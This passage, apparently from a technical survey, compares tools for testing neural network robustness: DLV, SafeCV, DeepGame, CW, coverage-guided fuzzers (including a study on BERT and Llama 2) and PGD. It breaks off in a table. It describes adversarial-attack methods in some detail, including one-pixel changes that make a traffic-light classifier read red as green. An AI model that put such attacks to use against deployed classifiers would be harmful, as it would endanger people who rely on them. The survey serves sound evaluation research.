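Two years later, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) reported a larger comparison in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. They ran several methods on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and counted the pixels each one changed. They again included DLV's tree search, apparently on the pixels, along with a stronger gradient method by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that flips the label. They also tested L0-TRE, a tool from Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. Using only the network's output scores, L0-TRE measures how much each pixel can lower the network's confidence, then changes the most influential pixels first.

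| Method | MNIST: pixels changed | MNIST: seconds | CIFAR-10: pixels changed | CIFAR-10: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |

DLV changed fewer pixels than JSMA but took far longer, though neither result is quite fair. JSMA had to reach every wrong label, including the difficult ones, while any one of them would do for DLV. The settings also let DLV's tree search run for up to 120 seconds, so its times partly reflect that limit. JSMA's time fell from ten minutes to about three seconds between the two comparisons, which used different hardware and probably different code.

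The Carlini and Wagner method was about ten times faster than DLV on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It changed fewer pixels than DLV on MNIST and the same number on CIFAR-10. L0-TRE, which doesn't use weights or gradients, did better than DLV on every measure and was about a thousand times faster on MNIST. Part of that speed comes from testing many images at once on a graphics processor, which Ruan and colleagues found made L0-TRE 38 times faster on the MNIST network.

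### What the guarantee requires

Huang and colleagues present DLV as an exhaustive search that is guaranteed to find any violation in the chosen region, whereas gradient methods can miss violations that exist. Later surveys disagree about this guarantee. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) calls the method sound and complete, which means roughly that its verdicts are correct and that it always reaches one. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) says that completeness is not guaranteed and that soundness is also difficult to guarantee. The 2021 survey follows Huang and colleagues' theorem, but the theorem depends on minimal steps, which they write are not practical to compute.

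The smallest possible change to a digital image is one grey level in one pixel. An exhaustive search could use steps of this size, but if each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image may stay the same or move one level up or down, there are about 10³⁷⁴ images to check. Even with larger steps and small groups of neurons, DLV's running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

DLV also relaxes the refinement between layers. In theory, the steps in a new layer must reproduce each old step exactly, but solving for this tends to give steps so small that the search takes too much computation. DLV accepts steps that match the old ones to within a chosen precision. This precision was 0.1 for the two-input network, a tenth of the original step, and 1.0 for the image classifiers, as large as the original step. A report of "safe" on an image classifier therefore means only that the search found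 no label change at the points it tested. The false "safe" report for the nine points around (3.59, 1.11) had the same limitation.

One way to repair the guarantee is to use a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast the network's scores can change. In the survey that supplied the toy network, Huang and colleagues credit later work with showing that such a constant can guarantee minimal steps. In the toy network, label 2's lead can fall by at most 44 times the larger of the changes in a and b. Suppose both inputs may move by up to 0.15 from (0, 1), and the tester checks a grid of 256 points spaced 0.01 apart. Every untested input is within 0.005 of a tested one, so its lead can be at most 0.22 lower. The smallest lead on the grid is 0.4, so label 2 wins everywhere in the region. The simple layer-by-layer bounds could not establish this without splitting the region.

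The same grid on a 784-pixel image would need 16⁷⁸⁴ points. Wu and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant to search such a grid gradually, raising the distance within which the image is proved safe while looking for closer violations. For one MNIST image of a 4, the nearest violation they found was at a straight-line distance of 2.84. They could prove the image safe only up to 0.012, so a violation could still exist between those distances.

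## Searching similar classifiers from outside: feature-guided tests

A year after DLV, two of its developers helped build SafeCV, a tool that ignores the network's weights, layers and gradients. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, used the image itself to choose which pixels to try first. They argued that a network's parameters can change as it keeps learning, and that any visual system is probably sensitive to the parts of an image that stand out to people. SafeCV is also outdated now, since its developers improved on it within a year. But they tested it on classifiers much like DLV's, which allows a rough comparison of searching from outside and from inside.

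### From an image to a map of likely pixels

SafeCV starts with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), a computer-vision method that doesn't use neural networks. SIFT blurs the image by different amounts and finds spots that are lighter or darker than their surroundings. Each spot becomes a keypoint with a position, a size and a response strength, which is higher if the spot persists across many levels of blur.

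SafeCV then picks a keypoint with probability proportional to its response strength, and picks a pixel from a bell curve centred on that keypoint, with a width equal to the keypoint's size. If an image has two keypoints with strengths of 3 and 1, the search picks the stronger one three times out of four. If that keypoint has a size of 2 pixels, then once it is picked, the pixel at its centre has a 4% chance of being chosen, a pixel two places to the side 2.4%, and a pixel four places to the side 0.5%. Bell curves never reach zero, so every pixel has some chance of being chosen, even far from any keypoint.

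This calculation doesn't use the network, so two classifiers with entirely different weaknesses get the same map. The map is only a first guess, which the search revises as it finds which changes work. Wicker and colleagues expect the search to work even from a random map, though more slowly. They don't report a run without SIFT, so it is unclear how much the keypoints help.

### A game with two players on the same side

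The search is a two-player game. Player I picks a keypoint, and player II picks pixels near it and raises or lowers their values. They repeat this on the altered image until the label changes or the image is further from the original than the tester allows. The payoff is one divided by the final distance. If distance is the number of changed pixels, a violation with five changes gives a payoff of 0.2 and one with ten gives 0.1. A failed play ends just beyond the limit, so its payoff is lower than that of any success.

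The payoff depends only on the label and the distance, so the search as described doesn't need the network's numerical scores. This makes it black-box in the strictest sense, unlike L0-TRE, which ranks pixels by their effect on the scores.

Player II can help player I, work against it or choose at random. In the experiments player II helps, and each move sets one whole pixel to its lowest or highest value. Because the players cooperate, the game is a single search that, for each move, selects first a part of the image and then a pixel within it.

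SafeCV searches the game with Monte Carlo tree search, which DLV also used in some tests. The original image is the root of a tree, and each branch is a possible move. The search follows branches to an unexplored image, adds the possible next moves, and completes the game at random from each one, using the keypoint map. It then credits the payoff to every move that led there.

The search chooses the branch with the highest score, which is the branch's average payoff plus a bonus of √(2 ln n / m), where n is the number of plays that have passed through the current image and m is the number that took this branch. Suppose that of ten plays, eight began at keypoint A with an average payoff of 0.10, and two began at keypoint B with an average of 0.05. A scores 0.86 and B scores 1.57, so the search tries B again despite its lower payoff. With payoffs this small, the bonus spreads the early plays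 fairly evenly. A branch's bonus shrinks as more plays take it, so the choice gradually comes to depend mostly on average payoffs.

### Compared with gradient methods

The strongest competing method was CW, an attack introduced by Carlini and Wagner (2016) in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It uses gradients to minimize the size of the change plus a penalty that drops to zero once a chosen wrong label has the highest score. The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient because it changes in whole steps. To reduce this number, CW first finds a violation with every pixel free to change. It then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient at that point to estimate how much the pixel contributes, restores the pixel that contributes least to its original value, and keeps it fixed. It repeats the search with the remaining pixels until it can no longer find a violation.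 JSMA instead starts with no changes and adds pixels.

Wicker and colleagues gave SafeCV up to a minute per image on 1,000 random images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared its average number of changes with figures from the CW paper, which covers two versions of JSMA:

| Method | Access | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | White-box | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| SafeCV | Black-box | 14.1 | 9 |
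| JSMA, gradients of final probabilities | White-box | 17 | 25 |
| JSMA, gradients of raw scores | White-box | 20 | 20 |

The CIFAR-10 figures are not directly comparable because, according to a footnote, CW's figure counts pixels while the others count dimensions, meaning individual colour values. A colour pixel has three, so CW's 5.8 pixels could be anything from 5.8 to 17.4 dimensions. Each SafeCV move can change all three values of a pixel, so its nine dimensions could be as few as three pixels. The table therefore does not show which method made smaller changes on CIFAR-10. MNIST images are grey, with one value per pixel, and there CW clearly changed fewer pixels.

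The networks and images also differed, because Wicker and colleagues copied the CW and JSMA figures instead of rerunning the attacks. The original CIFAR-10 figure for CW is in fact 5.9. For this best-case average, Carlini and Wagner targeted every wrong label and kept the result for the easiest one. The average also counts zero changes for images the network already misclassified. Their CIFAR-10 network was right about 80% of the time, so the average for correctly classified images would be about 7.4. SafeCV measures changes from the label the network originally gave, right or wrong, so its average includes no such zeros.

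### One pixel on a traffic light

The fastest results came from a network that classifies traffic lights. The company Nexar had published more than 18,000 dashboard-camera images for a competition, labelled red, green or no light, and the winning network was more than 90% accurate. Each input had 112 by 112 pixels, or 37,632 colour values. SafeCV changed the network's classification by altering an average of 4.85 of these values, equivalent to fewer than two pixels. It took 0.303 seconds per image, including reading and writing files.

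In a second test, Wicker and colleagues looked for changes that would make the network classify an image as green. They left out images it already labelled green, and SafeCV succeeded on all 500 remaining images. On average, it changed 3.23 values and took 0.21 seconds. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network label a red light as green with 90% confidence.

A tester could find violations this close to the original image by exhaustive search. The image has 12,544 pixels, and setting each one to its lowest or highest value gives 25,088 one-pixel changes. Checking them all would take about 2.5 seconds at 10,000 images a second. SafeCV was faster, but without a comparison against randomly chosen pixels, its speed could be due as much to the network's weakness as to the keypoint map.

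Larger images needed many more changes. Wicker and colleagues show four examples on VGG-16, each with between 113 and 287 changes to an image of 50,176 pixels. The example with 113 changes had a minor error, with the label changing from great white shark to tiger shark.

They also tested whether such violations persist when the image is printed. They altered a photograph of a traffic light, printed it and photographed the print from several angles and distances. YOLO, a network that finds objects in images, still identified the light as an oven, a television screen or a microwave. The paper gives examples but no success rate.

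### Compared with DLV

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had 600,810 and 1,250,858 weights, the same numbers as the networks used to test DLV, and came from the same public training code. This is the closest match between the two original papers, though training the same design twice can produce different weights.

SafeCV's developers count changed values, while Huang and colleagues give DLV's average L1 and L2 distances. For MNIST, the count puts upper limits on these distances, because no pixel can change by more than 1. If 14.1 of 784 pixels change on average, the average L1 distance is at most 0.018 and the average L2 distance at most about 0.13. DLV's distances were 0.09 and 0.27 at the setting where it succeeded on 98% of images. The outside search therefore seems to have made smaller changes than the search through the first hidden layer. But the two tests used different random images,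 and SafeCV's developers don't give a success rate. There are no average DLV distances for CIFAR-10 to compare.

Times are even harder to compare. DLV took one to two minutes per MNIST image on a laptop. SafeCV had a one-minute limit, and its developers don't specify the hardware for this test. Different machines could easily account for a twofold difference.

Wu and colleagues later compared SafeCV with the other tools on the same networks and hardware. SafeCV took 12 seconds per MNIST image and 26 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, about 15 times faster than DLV on MNIST and six times faster on CIFAR-10. However, it changed 28 pixels on MNIST and 9.2 on CIFAR-10, more than twice as many as DLV.

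The settings suggest that this comparison is mostly between two versions of an outside search, one of which ran for longer, rather than between searching inside and outside the network. DLV apparently worked on the pixels and ran in a mode called "sift_twoPlayer", so its search used much the same keypoint game as SafeCV's.

The comparison with CW is more informative. On MNIST, CW changed a quarter as many pixels as SafeCV in slightly more time. On CIFAR-10, CW made smaller changes and was faster. SafeCV's times on CIFAR-10 averaged 26 seconds with a standard deviation of 78, so a few images must have taken very long. Searching from outside was quick when almost any small change would do, as with the traffic lights, but gradients were better at finding the smallest possible change, and the outside search wasn't reliably faster at that task.

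### What a finished search would prove

Wicker and colleagues prove that if both players cooperate and the search explores the whole tree, it finds the closest violation among all images reachable in steps of a fixed size. If the steps are small enough, a second theorem uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the images in between, as with the toy network's grid.

The first of three obstacles to this guarantee is the size of the game. The paper puts it at about 1000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, for small images such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about 50,000¹⁰⁰ for images the size of VGG-16's. Many plays lead to the same image, because the order of the changes doesn't matter. But even after dividing by the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders of 20 moves, about 4 × 10⁴¹ images remain in the small-image case. Checking them at 10,000 a second would take about 10³⁰ years.

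Another problem is the step size. The theorem allows steps of at most 2ℓ/ħ, where ħ is the Lipschitz constant and ℓ is the smallest change in confidence that can accompany a change of label. But two images on either side of a boundary can have different labels and almost identical confidences. If pixel values can vary continuously, ℓ can be arbitrarily close to zero, and no step is small enough. The paper suggests estimating ℓ from the training and test images. These are usually much further apart than two images at a boundary, so the estimate would be too large and the guarantee would fail. The experiments didn't use small steps either, since every move set a pixel to its lowest or highest value.

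A tester who has only the network's outputs would also need someone else to supply the Lipschitz constant, because tools that compute it generally need the weights.

In practice, the search stops when its best result hasn't improved for a set number of rounds, such as 10 or 20. Wicker and colleagues show two MNIST images on which it settled on a two-pixel violation in fewer than 50 rounds, and report confirming that these were optimal. If pixels can only be changed to black or white, confirming this means ruling out every one-pixel change, which takes at most 1,568 tests. Ruling out every two-pixel change takes about 1.2 million tests, or two minutes at 10,000 a second, and ruling out every three-pixel change takes 640 million, or about 18 hours. No tester could rule out all the smaller changes this way for a violation with 14 changed pixels, which is close to SafeCV's average on MNIST.

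### Bounds from both sides

Wu and colleagues, who include all three of SafeCV's developers, turned the game into DeepGame, a tool meant to bound the distance to the nearest violation from above and below. Tree search supplies the upper bound, since any violation it finds shows that the nearest one is no further away. A* search, together with a Lipschitz constant, supplies the lower bound.

In the toy network, label 2 leads by 5 at (0, 1) and the Lipschitz constant is 44, so no violation can be closer than 5/44, or about 0.114. (The nearest is about 0.159 away.) A* calculates this minimum remaining distance for each altered image, adds the distance already covered, and continues from the image with the smallest total. Once it has ruled out every image up to some distance, that distance, minus a small allowance for the gaps between grid points, becomes the lower bound. This version also drops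 ℓ and uses the label's actual lead at each grid point, which can stay well above zero in a safe region.

The gap between the bounds closes very slowly. A round of tree search typically takes minutes, and a round of A* can take hours once the tree is large. For the MNIST image of a 4 whose bounds stayed far apart, Wu and colleagues also tried letting only some pixels change. For the same number of rounds, the gap was wider when more pixels could change.

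DeepGame can also make the two players compete. Player I looks for the part of the image where changes do the least harm, while player II tries to change the label. On a CIFAR-10 image of a ship divided into ten parts, changing a single colour value in any of the three most influential parts could change the label. With a total change of more than 1.75 in Euclidean distance, altering any one of the ten parts could change it.

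When the aim is only to find violations, DeepGame can give up the lower bound and inflate the estimated remaining distance, which steers A* towards images that look close to a violation. In this mode it changed 6.11 pixels in about 4 seconds on MNIST and 2.86 pixels in about 5 seconds on CIFAR-10, beating CW on both distance and time. It ranked pixels by how strongly the network's output responded to them, which requires grey-box access but no gradients. However, CW may have been at a disadvantage because Wu and colleagues limited it to 100 iterations, whereas Carlini and Wagner had used 10,000 for each setting when comparing designs for their attack. With more iterations, CW might have found smaller changes, but it would have taken even longer.

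## Fuzzing guided by neuron activity

SafeCV and DeepGame search directly for inputs that change the network's label. Other tools use coverage-guided fuzzing, in the hope that new activity inside the network leads to new failures. Several of these tools also follow gradients. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether new activity has much to do with failures.

### Counting neurons instead of lines of code

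Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage with their tool DeepXplore. Given a set of test inputs T and a threshold t, it is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds t on at least one input:

NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : a(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

Here N is the set of neurons and a(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x. The toy network has five hidden neurons if the dead one is left out. Two inputs give these activations:

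| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| (0.15, 0.9) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 5.25 | 2 |

With a threshold of 0, the first input covers four of the five neurons, or 80%, and the second raises coverage to 100%. With a threshold of 1, coverage goes from 40% to 60%.

Suppose again that the network must assign label 2 to every input within 0.16 of (0, 1). Both inputs in the table pass, so a tester can reach full coverage at threshold 0 without finding a failure. Coverage still helps a little, because neuron 4 is on for only about a third of the allowed inputs, and these include all the violations. Among the inputs that switch it on, about one in 2,700 is a violation, compared with one in 8,300 overall. But once neuron 4 has been on, coverage can't rise any further, so it can't guide the rest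 of the search.

Later measures make full coverage harder to reach. K-multisection coverage divides the range of each neuron's activations on the training data into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts activations outside that range at either end, and strong activation coverage counts only those above it. Top-k coverage counts neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one input. TensorFuzz, the tool from Odena and Goodfellow, requires a new input's activations in the next-to-last layer to be at least a minimum distance from earlier ones.

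The results depend heavily on the settings. Demir, Eniser and Sen (2019) found in *DeepSmartFuzzer* that, with TensorFuzz's original distance, every small mutation could count as new on their networks, so they chose larger distances.

### One round of fuzzing

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical fuzzing loop that uses no gradients. The tool keeps a pool of image batches and favours those it has seldom used. It takes some images from a batch as seeds and mutates each one several times at random. For example, it might rotate an image of a 3 by a few degrees and then brighten it. It can rotate, shift, scale or shear each image only once, because repeating such changes could make the image meaningless. It can repeat changes to brightness, contrast, blur and noise as long as the pixels stay within set limits.

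DeepHunter then runs the mutated images through the network. If the network gives a mutated 3 another label, the tool stores the image as a failure. The remaining images, which the network still labels correctly, form a new batch. If this batch adds coverage, DeepHunter puts it in the pool for further mutation, which can produce failures later.

DeepSmartFuzzer, from Demir and colleagues, doesn't use gradients either. It divides the image into nine regions and uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose a region and a change of contrast, brightness or blur. The reward is the increase in coverage, whereas SafeCV's tree search rewards small changes that flip the label.

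Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, replace random mutations with steps along the gradient of

(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) − c + λ(n₁ + … + n₁₀)

where c is the network's confidence in the original label, c₁ to c₄ are its confidences in the next four labels, and n₁ to n₁₀ are the activations of ten selected neurons. The number λ sets how much the neurons count. Without them, this is an ordinary gradient attack on the label, so a failure found by DLFuzz may owe nothing to coverage. DeepXplore also uses gradients, but it tests several networks at once and looks for inputs on which they disagree.

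*Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2020) presents ADAPT, which follows the gradients of only ten hidden neurons. ADAPT scores neurons on 29 features, such as their layer, the size of their weights and how often they have been active. During the search, it learns which kinds of neurons to select by combining the scoring rules that have added the most coverage.

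| Tool | How it chooses a change | Uses gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Disagreement between networks, plus inactive neurons | Yes |
| TensorFuzz | Random noise | No |
| DLFuzz | Competing labels, plus ten selected neurons | Yes |
| DeepHunter | Random image transformations | No |
| DeepSmartFuzzer | Tree search for the largest coverage gain | No |
| ADAPT | Ten neurons, selected by a rule it learns | Yes |

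### Head-to-head comparisons

Guo and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on six image classifiers, using 20 images for each. On VGG-16, DLFuzz took 3.5 seconds per failing input and DeepXplore took 10.5. On ResNet-50, which has about 94,000 neurons, DLFuzz took 16.7 seconds, longer than DeepXplore. Guo and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the time DLFuzz spent selecting neurons. Keeping track of neurons can therefore take as much time as a better search saves.

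Lee and colleagues ran a larger comparison on four networks, with the same time limit for every tool. The small digit classifiers got ten minutes per image for 20 images, and the large photograph classifiers got an hour per image for ten images. All the tools had to stay within the same average distance of the original. The four gradient-based competitors shared ADAPT's basic loop and differed mainly in how they selected neurons, so this was not a test of DeepXplore and DLFuzz in their original form. The results for two of the networks, with neuron coverage as the guide, were as follows (inputs tried and failing inputs are averages per image):

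| Method | LeNet-5: inputs tried | LeNet-5: failing inputs | VGG-19: inputs tried | VGG-19: failing inputs | VGG-19: different wrong labels, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 35,602 | 3,975 | 12,029 | 5,301 | 265 |
| DLFuzz, mixed strategies | 32,742 | 184 | 11,845 | 2,131 | 100 |
| Random neurons | 30,687 | 225 | 12,778 | 1,135 | 56 |
| DeepXplore | 36,188 | 39 | 10,211 | 695 | 25 |
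| DLFuzz, best single strategy | 31,659 | 2 | 12,889 | 4,713 | 9 |
| TensorFuzz | 89,290 | 0 | 15,173 | 0 | 0 |

TensorFuzz tried 2.5 times as many inputs as ADAPT on LeNet-5 and 1.3 times as many on VGG-19 because it didn't compute gradients. It found no failures in about seven million inputs across the four networks. On the same networks, following the gradients of ten randomly selected neurons found hundreds of failures per image, so gradients were clearly worth computing in this setting.

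The case for coverage is weaker. DeepXplore's rule of selecting neurons that have never been active follows the idea of coverage most literally, but when guided by neuron coverage, it found fewer failures than random selection on all four networks. ADAPT reached the highest coverage and usually found the most failures, but it also had a better way of selecting neurons, so its success doesn't show that higher coverage helps find failures. Lee and colleagues themselves found that coverage was closely related to the variety of wrong labels but not to the number of failing inputs. On VGG-19, DLFuzz's best single strategy found 4,713 failing inputs per image but only nine different wrong labels, because it kept selecting the same neurons and producing similar images.

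The comparison also lacks a plain random search that records no activations. Even TensorFuzz tried only about 150 inputs a second on LeNet-5. A random search that ran the same network on large batches of images might try many more in ten minutes, though at TensorFuzz's success rate it would still find nothing.

Demir and colleagues compared three fuzzers that don't use gradients: DeepSmartFuzzer, TensorFuzz and their own version of DeepHunter. Each had between two and 24 hours to produce about 1,000 inputs that added coverage. On LeNet-5, DeepSmartFuzzer raised neuron coverage by 2.2 percentage points, DeepHunter by 0.5 and TensorFuzz by 0.1. On the smaller LeNet-1, none raised it within two hours. When no input adds coverage, DeepSmartFuzzer's tree search gets no reward and behaves much like a random search, as staged sampling does when every input gets the same score.

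Demir and colleagues report failures only for their own tool, at 6% to 18% of its new inputs, depending on the coverage measure. Their experiment therefore shows which tool increases coverage fastest but not which finds the most failures. Higher coverage is still a goal of newer fuzzers. Li, Wong and colleagues try to increase several coverage measures at once in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), and Dan, Admodisastro and colleagues list higher neuron coverage among their tool's advantages in *AdapFuzzer* (2026). Higher coverage helps in finding violations only if coverage predicts them.

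### Does coverage predict failures?

A larger test set will usually have both higher coverage and more failures, even if the two are otherwise unrelated, so a fair test has to compare sets of the same size. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared 200 sets of 1,000 images for a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10. It ranked the sets by their share of adversarial images, which are images altered to fool the network, and by sign-sign coverage, which checks whether switching one neuron on or off can also switch a neuron in the next layer. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.54, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones, so sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage. None of the five other coverage measures in the study had even a moderate positive correlation with the share of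 adversarial images.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether networks on which the test set reaches higher coverage are also harder to fool. It found little connection, and higher neuron coverage was weakly associated with networks being easier to fool. This is evidence against using coverage to judge a network's quality, but it doesn't rule out coverage as a guide for a fuzzer.

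The best-known criticism of neuron coverage came from Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues in 2020. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Harel-Canada's group showed that increasing neuron coverage can make inputs less natural, and that coverage can be negatively correlated with finding faults. An unnatural image may not count as a violation if a person can't tell what its label should be.

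Coverage-guided tests may still find failures that other tests miss. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, re-examined work by Yan and colleagues, who had found a coverage-guided method less effective than a gradient-based one. Yang and colleagues found that retraining networks on gradient-based examples did not repair the defects found by the coverage-guided method, even when they restricted that method to image changes with a usable gradient. A developer who tests and retrains only with gradient attacks could therefore leave these defects in place. This supports using the two methods together, but it doesn't establish that coverage made the coverage-guided method useful, since the two methods also change images in different ways.

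*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of the field, cites a study which found that high-coverage tests work largely because the tools that generate them are also designed to fool the network. This is consistent with DLFuzz, whose formula includes a term for changing the predicted label. The survey also reports that surprise coverage, which measures how far an input's activations are from those on the training data, is positively correlated with finding errors, while measures based on individual neurons' outputs are not. But other experiments have produced conflicting results for surprise coverage.

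### Measuring whole layers

One response to the criticism was to measure how neurons vary together instead of counting them one at a time. Yuan and colleagues proposed such a measure, NLC, in 2023. For a layer with m neurons, it is

NLC = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

where cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) is the covariance of two neurons' activations over the test set, or the variance if i and j are the same neuron. The score for a network is the sum over its layers. NLC needs no threshold and takes the whole range of activations into account.

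Kim and colleagues point out that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If a neuron's output is +10 on one input and −10 on another, its variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring inputs that would lower the score, but the final score then depends on the order of the inputs. It is 62.5 if the inputs with outputs of ±5 come first, because the tool keeps all four, and 100 if they come last, because the tool ignores them.

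The effect also appears on real networks. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest NLC score was up to 10.4% below the highest. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total on every network and dataset they tried, so NLC mostly reflects that layer even though it is meant to reflect all of them. They still consider NLC potentially useful for guiding a fuzzer, which only has to select the next input to keep.

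Kim and colleagues also question how Yuan and colleagues evaluated NLC. That evaluation assumed that an ordinary test set should score higher than a set of slightly altered images that keep their labels, because the altered images do not fool the network. Kim and colleagues made 101 deliberately flawed versions of CIFAR-10 classifiers and counted how many each set exposed. The ordinary set exposed 44 and the altered set 46, which is a small difference but contradicts the assumed order. Moving an image closer to a boundary between labels can make it a better test even if its label does not change.

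### Choosing varied inputs without looking inside

If coverage mostly reflects how varied the inputs are, a tester could measure variety directly. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan et al., 2021) does this without access to the activations of the network being tested. A separate, already trained network converts each image into a feature vector. The geometric diversity of a set of images is the determinant of VVᵀ, where the rows of V are these vectors. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, this is 1 − cos²θ, which is 0 for duplicates and 1 for vectors at right angles. For larger sets, the determinant measures how much space the vectors span, so adding a near-copy of an image brings it close to zero.

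Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared sets of the same size and found that geometric diversity indicated the number of faults better than neuron coverage and its variants did. They concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of faults. One version of surprise coverage did not correlate significantly with faults on any of their networks, which conflicts with the result in the 2025 survey.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counts. Aghababaeyan and colleagues group similar misclassified images and treat each group as one fault, so 100 near-identical failures count once. This suits a developer looking for different problems to fix, and it favours varied test sets. A tester who needs only one violation gains less from variety. Selecting tests by geometric diversity is also limited to existing images, so it can't find a failure that none of them triggers.

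### Language models

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on language models, including BERT, T5 and a version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added 5,000 altered texts that it misclassified. On Llama 2, strong activation coverage rose from 45% to between 62% and 68%, depending on how they altered the texts.

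Nearly all the new activity came from unfamiliar text, whether or not the model made a mistake. Ren and colleagues also added 5,000 texts with similar changes that left the model's answer the same. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" made no difference, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" flipped the answer. For models of Llama 2's type, the harmless changes raised strong activation coverage by 21.8 percentage points on average and the harmful ones by 22.6. Over all the measures and types of model, the difference averaged only about 0.3 points, though many of the differences were statistically significant.

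Neuron coverage had little room to increase at low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.25, the original texts already gave BERT 100% coverage. NLC fell on all three models when Ren and colleagues added the failing texts.

Coverage did better as a measure of variety. It ranked test sets in the expected order of variety in 44 of 56 cases, and in the expected order of balance between classes in 30 of 33. The sets expected to be less varied consisted of many slightly altered copies of a few texts, a design borrowed from Yuan and colleagues. Kim and colleagues object that such copies can still produce varied activations in a network. On CIFAR-10, a set built from 100 well-chosen images produced almost the same range of activations as the full test set.

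Ren and colleagues also ran a fuzzer on classification tasks. From 1,000 seed texts, it generated 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. They compared random mutation with versions that kept a text for further mutation if it raised coverage:

| Guidance | Failing texts out of 10,000 | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 | Not reported |
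| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 |

The 15 extra failures with neuron coverage are too few to distinguish from chance. Using all three measures raised the success rate from 15.9% to 20.5%, a real gain per test, but this guidance finds failures faster only if a guided test takes less than about 1.3 times as long as a random one. Random mutation does the same work as the version with neuron coverage, except for the recording, so it should take no more than 97 seconds. At that speed it would find at least 16 failures a second, compared with about eight for the version that uses all three measures, so a tester with a fixed amount of time would do better without guidance.

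Better engineering might speed up the recording, and Ren and colleagues suggest larger batches and parallel computation. The failures were also very common, at about one text in six, so guidance could do little to help. When failures are rare, even a signal that is slow to record can be worth using, but only if it leads the search towards them. Of these comparisons, the one by Lee and colleagues comes closest to testing this. In it, TensorFuzz followed coverage without gradients through seven million inputs and found nothing.

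## Defended image classifiers whose gradients mislead the tester

The classifiers on which gradients succeeded and TensorFuzz failed were ordinary. Developers have also altered networks to withstand attacks, and in some of these networks the gradients are zero, random or wrong. A tester who relies on those gradients can report a fragile classifier as robust.

### Following the gradient in small steps

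The fast gradient sign method takes one large step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, helped make the standard attack, takes many small ones:

1. Start at a random point within the allowed distance ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of a loss, a number that rises as the right label becomes less likely.
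3. Move every pixel up or down by a small amount α, whichever raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2, then perhaps start again from another random point.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))), where L is the loss and Π is the correction in step 4. In the toy network, where each input may change by up to 0.16, a run starting at (0, 1) with α = 0.1 first moves to (0.1, 0.9), which cuts label 2's lead from 5 to 2.5. The next step would reach (0.2, 0.8), which exceeds that limit, so the correction moves both inputs back to (0.16, 0.84), where label 1 wins.

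Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses were nearly the same every time. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they couldn't rule out isolated points with a higher loss. They also trained networks on images altered by PGD, which is called adversarial training. Under their strongest attacks, their MNIST network was 89% accurate and their CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate. These figures are now out of date, but adversarial training is still the usual point of comparison for other defences.

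### A staircase

Suppose a classifier has a single input x between 0 and 1, and the correct label's lead over the other labels is 0.35 − x. The original input is 0 and the tester may change it by up to 0.5, so any x above 0.35 in that range is a violation. The slope of the lead is −1 everywhere, so PGD soon finds a violation.

Now the developer adds a step that rounds x down to the nearest tenth. The lead becomes a staircase:

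| Input x | Lead of the right label |
|---|---|
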